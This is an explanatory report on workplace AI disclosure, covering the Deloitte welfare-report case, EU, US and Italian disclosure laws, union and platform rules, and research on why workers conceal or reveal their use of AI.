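# Disclosing AI work: what the rules require and how workers and employers respond

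## What is AI disclosure at work, and who tells whom?

AI disclosure at work means telling someone with an interest in a piece of work that an AI system did all or part of it. The disclosure may go to a manager, client, reader, employee or government office. It has become a bigger issue with the spread of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images and code on request. Finished work seldom carries a reliable trace of such software, so a person who receives a report or an email usually cannot tell whether the sender used AI. Legislators, publishers and employers have begun to write rules about when people must disclose AI use, and researchers have begun to study how people respond to those rules.

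People who commission or read a report might care whether AI helped write it. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer systems that automatically penalise welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book that does not exist. The review also cited non-existent academic papers and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

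A corrected version appeared in early October. According to a newspaper account, *Deloitte AI report* (2025), its methodology section mentioned a tool chain built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which Deloitte had used to fill "traceability and documentation gaps". The department held the licence for the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, so some officials may well have known that Deloitte had used it, but readers of the July version had no way to know. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press (2025) asked whether AI had produced the errors. A note in the new version, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, stated that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content".

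The officials who paid for the report could have used the information to ask for a lower price, or for a person to check every footnote before publication. The report credited Crawford with a book she never wrote. A welfare recipient contesting a penalty would want to know whether anyone had read the judgment. Rudge objected that the firm had used AI for "a core analytical task" and buried the admission, while the department held that the substance of the report stood. People disagree about whether the method matters when the conclusions hold up, depending on what they need the work for.

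### Generated, assisted or performed

AI-generated work is output, such as text, images or code, that an AI system produced and people changed little. AI-assisted work is output that a person made with some help from AI. AI-performed work is a task or job function that an AI system carries out in place of a person, such as answering customers or scoring job applicants.

These definitions are harder to apply than they look. Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to report AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* classify text by who made the first draft, so text created by an AI tool counts as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". A novelist who prompts a chapter and then rewrites every sentence must therefore report it, while one who writes a chapter and has the software polish every sentence need not, though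 a reader might find the second chapter more machine-like. By the ordinary test of how much a human changed, the rewritten chapter would count as AI-assisted.

European officials draw the line differently. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce. The European Commission (2026) treats content that mixes human and AI material as synthetic for this purpose, with an exception for standard editing such as spellchecking. The boundary is unsettled for translation. Amazon classes a translation by an AI tool as AI-generated. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also called for marks on AI translations, according to the law firm Covington, but the final July text left them out, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

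Everyday work does not fit neatly into the categories either. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. But AI rarely did most of a task. Full or nearly full handover was most common in designing software, at 10%, and was below 7% for every other task. The usual case is probably a nearly unedited AI paragraph in a document that is otherwise the worker's own. The paragraph is AI-generated and the document is AI-assisted, and a form that allows only one answer cannot record both.

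Whether AI assists with a task or performs it can depend on who sends the result. Under the Commission's reading, a support service that uses AI to draft replies to complaints need not disclose this if staff properly review and send the drafts and act as the customer's main contact. If the system replies on its own, the service must tell customers, even if staff could have stepped in and the wording is the same. One in five of Epoch AI's respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis. Epoch AI cautions that this does not necessarily mean anyone lost a job.

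### Four directions

AI disclosure at work usually means workers telling employers or clients that they used AI. A manager who knows that a junior analyst used AI can check for typical errors, such as invented sources, and can keep confidential files out of outside software. A client can do the same and can also try to renegotiate the price. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) collected accounts of recent AI-aided tasks, and some respondents would tell colleagues but not clients. Only 52 people completed the survey, most of them heavy AI users from the researchers' own networks, so it can illustrate people's reasons but not how common those reasons are. Sometimes workers tell a platform instead of a client. Amazon's guidelines require authors to tell Amazon but do not require them to tell people who buy the book.

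Firms tell customers or audiences that they use AI. A customer who knows that a chatbot is answering can ask for a person or check the advice elsewhere, and a reader can give an article less weight. EU law has required some notices of this kind since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the purpose is to let people make informed decisions and adjust how far they rely on AI. The notice has to reach the person, so the Commission does not accept a generic word like "assistant", or a line that appears only in the terms and conditions, as notice that a customer is talking to a machine.

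One form of AI disclosure is employers telling workers that software ranks their performance or will take over part of their job. Workers who know this can contest a decision, retrain, bargain or look for another job. Employers seem to tell them little. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 49% of US employees surveyed in August 2026 said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. This measure is indirect, because a plan for adopting AI is broader than notice that AI is judging you. Another clue comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Either forecast may be wrong, but workers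 who rely on theirs are making plans without knowing what their bosses expect.

Employers report to governments, which could use the information to direct retraining money, forecast unemployment claims or decide whether to legislate. In the United States, governments get some of it from WARN notices, the advance warnings that larger employers must give of mass layoffs, and some from surveys. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Because the question is about total employment, a firm that replaced ten clerks with software and hired ten engineers would truthfully report no change.

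In any of these directions, people can learn about AI use in several ways. Voluntary disclosure means revealing it without being required to. Passive disclosure, a weaker form, means revealing it only when asked. Mandatory disclosure is required by a law, a contract or a platform's rules, and may come with a review exemption, which lifts the duty if a qualified person has checked the AI's output. Exposure means someone else discovers the AI use. In the Deloitte case, disclosure came only after exposure, when the statement about GPT-4o mainly served to explain an embarrassment. If the July version had included that statement, the department's readers would have known where to look for errors.

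### Hidden action and signalling

The economic idea of hidden action helps explain how people behave around AI disclosure at work. Hidden action occurs when the buyer of work cannot see how the seller did it. Suppose a consultant quotes forty hours for a market study and AI lets her finish in twenty-five. She might bill for twenty-five, or she might bill for forty and either take the spare time off or use it to check the figures. The client receives a study in each case and cannot easily tell which happened.

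Buyers have some remedies, and AI weakens each of them. They can pay for results instead of hours, which works if they can judge the results. In the Australian case, a reader spotted the problem from a book title because they knew what Crawford writes about. Buyers can also monitor work for AI use, but watermarks and detection tools remain imperfect and easy to get round, according to Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school. Or they can ask whether AI was used, but Walther sees the same difficulty there as in any disclosure rule, because it relies on the honesty of someone with a reason to conceal the answer.

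When people can't see someone's skill directly, they infer it from things that skilled people find easier to do than others. These things are called signals. A well-argued, cleanly written memo used to be a fair signal of ability and effort because careless or untrained people struggled to write one. Software can now supply the polish in seconds, so polish is weaker evidence, and observers may turn to other clues, including whether the writer used AI.

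Disclosure therefore also signals something about the worker. One respondent to Wei and colleagues feared that others would conclude "that I didn't do any work... as if I don't think for myself". Worries about what visible behaviour suggests about one's skill, effort or judgement are called image concerns, and the loss of trust, standing or pay that people fear is called the AI penalty. People can also worry about seeming sceptical of AI. A lecturer in the same survey preferred not to tell colleagues about a trial of AI that had gone badly, because they were "in love with AI".

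Hidden action makes it possible to stay silent about using AI, and signalling can make silence attractive. Where most people who use AI disclose it, a client will assume that an unlabelled report is human work, so an undisclosed chatbot draft misleads the client more than it would where nobody expected a label.

### How many people use AI at work

Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, tracks only generative AI. The share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey and reports that 39.2% of employed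 adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but that AI assisted only 6.3% of all work hours.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary more. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, while the Census Bureau found about 18% after it broadened its question in November 2025. The Census Bureau samples even the smallest businesses and asks only about the previous two weeks, and these differences in sample and wording probably account for much of the gap. The Census figures have also been rising. The figure for firms with 250 or more staff had reached 40.7% by the October 2026 release, according to a chart in Willison's (2026) *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

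For disclosure, the variation in AI use within occupations matters more than the totals. In the St. Louis Fed's data, 87.3% of computer and information research scientists and 7.6% of receptionists used AI, but most jobs fall between these extremes. Fewer than 3% of work tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. A client who knows only that the work came from an accountant or a marketing manager learns little about whether AI was used. The client would learn almost nothing from disclosure if everyone, or no one, used AI for the task.

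### Should there be a duty to tell?

The main argument for a duty to disclose is that recipients bear the risk but don't know whether AI was used. People who know that AI wrote something can check for the mistakes AI typically makes and decide how far to rely on it. Another reason to disclose is to avoid taking undue credit. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents would mention AI because otherwise "I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve". Walther also worries that if AI use stays systematically hidden, people will stop trusting work that humans did.

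Opponents of a disclosure duty can argue that if nobody can check compliance, only honest workers will disclose, and if they also suffer an AI penalty, they are penalized for following the rule. It is also hard to say how much AI use should require disclosure. Walther gives the example of a graphic designer who takes first concepts from AI and refines them extensively by hand. Several of Wei and colleagues' respondents were willing to describe how they had used AI, but feared that a simple label would erase their own contribution. Readers may also stop noticing disclosures that appear everywhere, a problem the Commission itself warns about and calls "banner blindness".

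Much of the disagreement is about whether recipients learn anything from a disclosure of AI use that the work does not already show. A client who can test a spreadsheet formula in a minute learns very little from it. The argument for a duty to disclose is much stronger for 237 pages of legal analysis, because almost nobody will check them line by line and the reader learns a good deal from knowing that AI was used.

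## Which laws, contracts and platform rules require disclosure?

Legislators have acted mainly where the person affected has little power to set terms, such as when a customer talks to a chatbot, a viewer watches an advertisement or software scores a worker. Where the two sides can bargain, unions, professional bodies and online marketplaces have written most of the rules. Several of the laws have not taken effect, and the EU has delayed its main duty towards workers by more than a year. The table shows where the main statutes stood in early December 2026.

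| Law | Who must tell whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies and the organisations that use their systems tell customers and audiences | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Advertisers tell viewers | In force since 9 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers tell workers and their representatives | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
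| California SB 947 | Employers tell workers whom they discipline or dismiss | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers tell job applicants | In force since October 2026 |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | Professionals tell clients, and employers tell workers | In force since 10 October 2025 |

### Firms to customers and audiences

The EU's AI Act separates providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a charity that drafts its newsletter with ChatGPT is a deployer. Article 50 requires each to disclose different things.

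Providers of systems that talk to people must build them to tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless a reasonably observant person would find it obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable format, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. A person reading a marked report won't notice the mark unless they run a tool that looks for it.

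A deployer that publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic but false image, recording or video of people, places or events, must tell people directly that AI made or altered it. The same applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deloitte's report on welfare penalties would probably have counted as such text if it had come out in the EU after August 2026. Whether it needed a disclosure would then have depended on whether the checks on it, which missed an invented book, counted as a review.

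Article 50 of the EU AI Act started on schedule, although much of the Act did not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Its only concession on transparency was to give providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the extra time did not apply to chatbot notices or deepfakes. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, content published before the duties began needs no label.

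The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the July regulation extended that treatment to somewhat larger firms. The regulation also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, while national regulators supervise most deployers. If a newspaper fails to label an AI-written article, a national authority would usually handle the case, while the AI Office would deal with a chatbot company that left out the required marks. It is hard to predict how strictly either will apply the rules. The Commission has published guidelines, and there is a code of practice on marking AI content, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, notes that the code is voluntary.

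New York requires disclosure of some invented people in advertisements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). It applies to businesses that produce or create an advertisement for their goods or services and know that a "synthetic performer" appears in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) gives the statute's definition of the term, which is a digital asset made or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognizable as any real person. The definition therefore excludes a digital copy of a living actor but may cover an extra animated with older software.

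The business must "conspicuously disclose" the synthetic performer, but the law does not specify the wording or form. The duty applies even if the advertisement misleads no one (Croke Fairchild, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). It also applies to advertisers based outside New York if the advertisement reaches people there. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers* lists the exceptions, which include audio-only advertisements, AI translation of a human performer's speech, and promotions for films or games that use the synthetic performer in the same way. The text leaves some questions open, such as whether the duty covers a synthetic face in a background crowd, which Mon discusses in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later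 one. A national advertiser could treat that as a small production cost, so the law probably relies more on advertisers' wish to avoid bad publicity than on the fine.

Like the EU, California regulates AI content nearer its source. Its AI Transparency Act requires large generative AI providers to put marks in what their systems produce. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill to strengthen that act and another that prohibits deleting a digital watermark, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

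US federal rules on AI disclosure in call centres are still proposals. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make call centres tell customers when they use AI and would let customers ask for a person in the United States. Some states have gone further. Utah requires a business to confirm that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. California has just passed AB 1609, which requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to a summary by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after signing. Callers who mistake a synthetic voice for a human one have no reason to ask for a person, but a duty to disclose at the start of the call would reach them too.

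### Employers to workers

Article 26(7) of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on telling workers about AI. Before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. In employment, the high-risk category covers systems that screen applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The clause doesn't require employers to explain how the system scores people. Another paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The maximum fines are the same as for Article 50.

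None of this applies yet. The July regulation postponed the Act's start date for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by the new date will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs performance-scoring software in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to notify its staff under Article 26(7). Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line, whatever the systems' age.

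Workers in the EU have some narrower protection in the meantime. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must tell people about decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Member states also had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law a directive on platform work. It requires companies that run delivery and ride-hailing apps to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or decide matters such as pay and account suspension. In Italy, Law 132 requires employers to tell workers about AI in cases listed in an older decree, mainly fully automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. These rules mostly cover software that acts alone, so they may not apply when a manager glances at a software-generated score before deciding.

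On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four union-sponsored bills regulating AI at work. One, SB 951, concerns layoff notices. Another, AB 1331, bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. A third, AB 1883, bars employers, with some exceptions, from using AI surveillance tools to recognise workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. AB 1883 does not restrict ordinary camera, location and time tracking, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*.

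The bill SB 947 requires public and private employers of any size to tell individual workers about AI. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), it covers any "automated decision system", defined as a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement and that materially affects people. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the result if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate.

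The duty to disclose comes after that check. Suppose a warehouse's software flags a picker as persistently slow, a supervisor confirms it from shift records, and the warehouse dismisses the picker. When it tells the picker, it must also give them a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the result. It must also name a contact, mention the picker's right to a description of their own data, and explain that retaliation is illegal. It need not explain how the system weighed the data or how reliable it is, so the picker may not learn why the score was low.

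Much depends on the word "primarily", which the statute does not define. An employer who believes that a manager gave the score only moderate weight will conclude that no notice is due, and the worker may never learn that there was a score. In a case about missing human review, once someone has shown that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps only if someone first suspects that software was involved. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and in court they can also seek punitive damages. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

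SB 7, an earlier version of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used automated decision systems, HR Dive reported. Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", and the sponsors dropped advance notice from SB 947. Workers who learn only when they are dismissed that software rated their calls can contest the decision, but they have lost the chance to adjust, bargain or look for another job beforehand. Another 2026 bill, AB 1898, would require employers to give notice 90 days before first deploying a workplace AI tool and bar them from using it until affected workers had returned signed copies, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

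Some Californian workers will get advance notice under the state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decision-making, which SB 947 leaves in place. The rules cover larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. From January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using technology in place of human judgement for decisions such as hiring, firing and allocating work.

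Connecticut's new law covers applicants as well as employees. Companies must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions, according to Giella's Newsweek report, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). New York City has had a notice rule for hiring tools since 2023. Connecticut's law also addresses layoff notices, as do California's SB 951 and New York's revised layoff form.

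### Professionals to clients

Italy has the broadest duty of this kind. Article 13 of Law 132 covers the intellectual professions, such as lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers. They may use AI only for supporting tasks, human intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients in clear, simple and complete language which AI systems they use. The stated reason is the client's trust. The duty has no threshold and no exemption for reviewed work, so an accountant who checks every figure an AI tool produced must still disclose the tool. The article sets no fine. Enforcement probably falls to the professional bodies and to clients who discover the undisclosed use and sue.

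American lawyers must sometimes tell clients that they use AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer must disclose AI use if the client asks or the engagement terms require it. A lawyer must also get informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that might reveal it to others, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers should also tell clients when the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case or when AI use affects the fee. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a published judgment usually would not need to tell the client, but one who relies on an AI tool's estimate of the odds at trial when advising a client to settle should. The opinion is advisory, and each state's disciplinary authority applies its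 own rules.

The Italian rule leaves lawyers little to decide, but a client may receive the same paragraph about AI from every professional and learn nothing from it. Under the American guidance, disclosures are more likely to matter, but lawyers decide which uses are significant, and they may prefer not to explain why a task took an hour instead of five. The bar opinion addresses part of that problem by allowing lawyers who charge by the hour to bill only for time actually worked. In California, one of the bills that Newsom has since signed prohibits lawyers from handing core legal tasks, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, whether or not the client knows.

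### Union agreements

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios required disclosure from both studios and writers. A studio had to tell a writer whether any material it provided was AI-generated or contained AI-generated text. Writers could use AI only with the studio's consent and in line with its policies, and a studio could not require them to use it.

The studio's duty to disclose AI use protected the writer's pay and credit. Screenwriters usually earn less for rewriting someone else's script than for writing an original one, and a studio might have handed over a chatbot's draft and called the job a rewrite. The agreement therefore specified that AI-generated text was not literary material and that AI could not be a writer. A writer who knew that a chatbot had produced the draft could claim the terms for original work. The disclosure thus had a definite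 monetary value, which is rare among disclosure rules. The 2023 terms ran until 1 May 2026.

Actors won a rule based more on consent. Under the 2023 agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, a producer needed an actor's consent to make or reuse a digital replica of them and had to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If a producer planned to use a synthetic performer where it would otherwise have hired a person, it had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over the job. New York's advertising law instead requires disclosure to viewers, who can at most think less of the brand.

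The journalists' union contract at the news organisation Politico required management to give 60 days' notice before introducing technology that would materially affect union members' duties, and required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico published AI-generated live summaries of political events and offered subscribers an AI tool that built reports from its journalism. The union filed a grievance, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement. The union did not have to uncover the AI use, since the summaries were on the website. Undisclosed AI use that leaves no public trace would be much harder to bring to arbitration.

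### Platforms

Online marketplaces also ask sellers about AI, but they don't always pass the answers on to buyers. Amazon's self-publishing service asks authors to declare AI use in text and images but doesn't show those declarations to readers. It can use them to watch for large numbers of low-quality books.

Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has required developers since January 2024 to describe their use of AI in a survey before release. It shows much of the answer on the game's page in the shop. The survey separates content made with AI in advance, such as artwork, from content that the game generates during play. For the second kind, developers must also tell Valve how they prevent illegal output. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the question to focus on what players see, hear or read, so developers need not report AI tools that only make their work more efficient,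 such as coding assistants.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, largely lets clients set the rules on AI use. Its terms forbid freelancers to rely heavily on generative AI for proposals or for the work itself if the client has restricted it. Upwork does not require freelancers to disclose AI use if the client has set no restriction.

The same job can therefore carry different disclosure duties on different platforms. An illustrator who generates a picture with AI must declare it to Amazon if she uses it on the cover of her own book, but Amazon does not tell the public. If she sells it to a game studio, the studio must tell Valve, which tells players. If she sells it through Upwork to a client who never mentioned AI, no one has to disclose it. All three companies rely on sellers to be honest, but they can remove a listing or close an account. Losing an account may hurt a small seller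 more than a $1,000 fine hurts an advertiser.

### Ordinary use inside a firm

Most AI use at work falls outside all of these rules. For example, an analyst at an insurance company might ask a chatbot to draft a memo on claims, edit two sentences and send it to her manager. Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to mark the text in a machine-readable format, but the mark may not survive copying, and the manager is unlikely to look for it. The company is the deployer, and it has to label only text that it publishes on matters of public interest. Article 26(7) and SB 947 require the company to tell the analyst about AI, but they place no duty on her. She also isn't a professional advising a client, has no union clause on AI, and doesn't sell anything on a platform.

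Different rules can apply once the memo leaves the company. If the company publishes it as a comment on flood policy, Article 50 may apply. If an Italian accountant attaches it to advice for a client, the accountant must disclose the use of AI. Inside the company, no statute described here would require her to disclose that AI wrote a memo like this, even if it could affect someone's bonus or a decision to close an office.

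Legislators may have had good reasons not to require employees to tell their employers about AI use. Unlike customers or job applicants, employers can write their own disclosure rules and discipline staff who break them, and a legal duty to report every use would put notices on millions of routine emails. But employers have to write and explain those rules, and Gallup's survey suggests that most have not even communicated a clear plan for AI. Where there is no policy, an employee who lies when a manager asks about AI may still be disciplined for dishonesty. An employee who isn't asked can decide whether to disclose, and will probably consider what she could lose by doing so.

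## When does it pay a worker to hide AI use?

A worker benefits from hiding AI use when she would lose more by disclosing it than she risks by staying silent. A manager who knows may think less of her work, assign her more, or conclude that software could do her job. Hiding it hurts her only if somebody finds out and holds it against her.

### Why workers keep quiet

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, described workers who had rebuilt their jobs around AI and told no one in *detecting the secret cyborgs*, a June 2023 post on his blog, One Useful Thing. Many companies had banned ChatGPT, and he had met people at such companies who used AI on their own phones instead. He thought workers also kept quiet because AI writing works best when readers believe a person wrote it, and because they feared training their own replacements.

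Reputation is probably the most common of these motives. A reference letter is much less persuasive if the reader learns that a chatbot wrote it, and the signer may face the AI penalty too. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found that removing the traces of AI could also make work look better and let people feel more expert than colleagues who left the traces in.

Workers seem much less troubled about hiding how little effort a task took than about misrepresenting their own voice or their ability to stand behind the work. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examined 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI system. When people discussed how much labour a piece of work reflected, 82% of the accounts described creating or allowing a false impression and 6% described resisting one. One software developer "had AI do all the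 work" while appearing to lead the project. When people discussed their voice or their ability to stand behind the work, there were 344 cases of resisting a false impression and 464 of creating or allowing one. A language model did most of the classification, and "allowing" includes simply sending an AI draft without comment, so these figures are better evidence of how little unease people felt than of how often they set out to deceive.

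Some workers hide AI use to keep the time they save. According to Hvylya's *Employees hide AI use from managers*, Mollick wrote in a later essay in The Economist that some employees "quietly work 90% less and see no reason to volunteer that information". Others doubted that their employer would share the gains, and they may be right. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of research on Danish workers, quotes the economist Anders Humlum as saying that two years of rapid change in how people work had not yet shown up in their pay. If AI speeds up a worker's tasks but her pay doesn't rise, free time may be her only gain, and she keeps it only while her manager doesn't know.

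A manager who knows that workers use AI may raise their targets. *Wharton professor says employees are hiding A.I. use* (Mollman, 2023) describes a leaked video in which the head of a marketing firm told staff that AI could do a day's writing in about 30 minutes, so they should produce 30 to 50 times their normal output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A worker who reveals that she can work faster gets a harder quota, so she learns to work at the old pace.

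Fear of replacement is a stronger version of the same worry. Mollick asked whether a boss who learned that someone had automated 90% of a job would dismiss 90% of the people doing it. Deel, a payroll company, cites an April 2026 ResumeBuilder survey of 1,000 US employees in which concealment was higher, at 74.3%, in companies that had already made layoffs. Fear of replacement could explain this, but companies that cut jobs may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly they police software. Some workers may also hide their methods to keep an edge over colleagues, as Cawley (2026) reported in *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you*.

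Where an employer bans AI, a worker who discloses using it admits to breaking the rules. Almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Bans may mostly hide AI use from the employer rather than stop it. Of the 27 organisations in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, only one reported no covert use, which it credited to early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Blocking may have worked there, or staff may have moved to their phones, where the organisation could not observe them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a numerical model in which bans leave the risk from workers' own AI tools close to its starting level.

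In some workplaces, workers have an incentive to exaggerate their AI use rather than hide it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees were overstating how much AI had helped them, even when it slowed them down. A worker whose boss rewards enthusiasm for AI might exaggerate her use to the boss and say nothing about it to her client.

Employers can remove some of these motives more easily than others. They can lift a ban with a single memo. Mollick suggested guarantees against AI layoffs and prizes worth up to a year's salary for workers who share useful methods. But workers have to believe the guarantee, and a company could break it after learning their methods. An employer also can't promise that clients will think just as highly of the work once they know how it was done.

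### Why silence doesn't give the user away

Economists have a standard argument, dating from the early 1980s, that hiding should be hard to sustain. Suppose five analysts each sell a report, having done 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the work by hand. A client will pay more for more handwork, and each analyst can prove her share at no cost. If all five stay silent, the client assumes the average, 50%, so the analysts at 100% and 75% do better by revealing their shares. The average among the silent ones falls to 25%, so the analyst at 50% reveals hers. The average then falls to 12.5%, and the analyst at 25% reveals hers too. The client can now infer that the one silent analyst did nothing by hand. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked here, a client would need no disclosure rule.

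The argument assumes that workers can prove good news, and for AI use they usually can't. An analyst who wrote every word can say so, but an analyst who wrote none can make the same claim. She could film herself working or sit in a supervised room, but both are more trouble than most reports justify. She could also hand over the document's editing history, but that wouldn't rule out AI use, because she could have retyped a chatbot's text from a second screen. An analyst who did use AI could easily prove it by showing the chat, but she gains nothing from that if the client prefers handwork. The client can't take silence as a sign of AI use, because workers who wrote everything themselves are silent too.

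AI detectors don't reliably distinguish AI writing from human writing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites tests in which widely used detectors classified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. An analyst writing in her second language might therefore fail a test that a careful AI user passes. *Flow-by-Flow* also points out that reviewers who can't verify disclosures must treat every submission as possibly AI-generated, so work that people did by hand takes more effort to check.

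Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, tested whether managers believe a denial of AI use. Two master's students, hired to act as junior analysts at a consulting firm, wrote four research briefs without AI and then revised them with ChatGPT. Ninety-two of the firm's managers judged both versions, and the researchers truthfully told 43 of them how the students had made each one. Among the managers who weren't told, 73% believed the unaided briefs involved ChatGPT and 78% believed the revised ones did, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who were told, 84% believed the revised briefs involved ChatGPT, but 44% also believed the unaided ones did, despite the truthful denial. The managers had never met the students, and they might be more likely to believe a denial from a trusted colleague.

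Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found a smaller effect. They let 491 people in the UK pay to destroy part of the bonus that others had earned by counting emojis, a task for which some of the workers could use AI. Participants destroyed an average of 9.7% of the bonus when they could see that a worker had not used AI, and 11.5% when they had only the worker's statement that this was the case. Neither figure differed reliably from the 9.8% they destroyed for workers who had no AI available. Every worker in the self-report group had to make a statement about AI, which Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge may have made denials look more suspicious than saying nothing would.

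A worker therefore loses little by staying silent. This may be why many freelancers settle for passive disclosure, the stance of 39% of those interviewed for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026). When workers stay silent, supervisors must also decide what to judge them by. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models a professor deciding whether to recommend a research assistant. A professor who keeps recommending people for routine work that AI could have done loses credibility, so in the model the professor does best to judge only by tasks that AI can't do alone.

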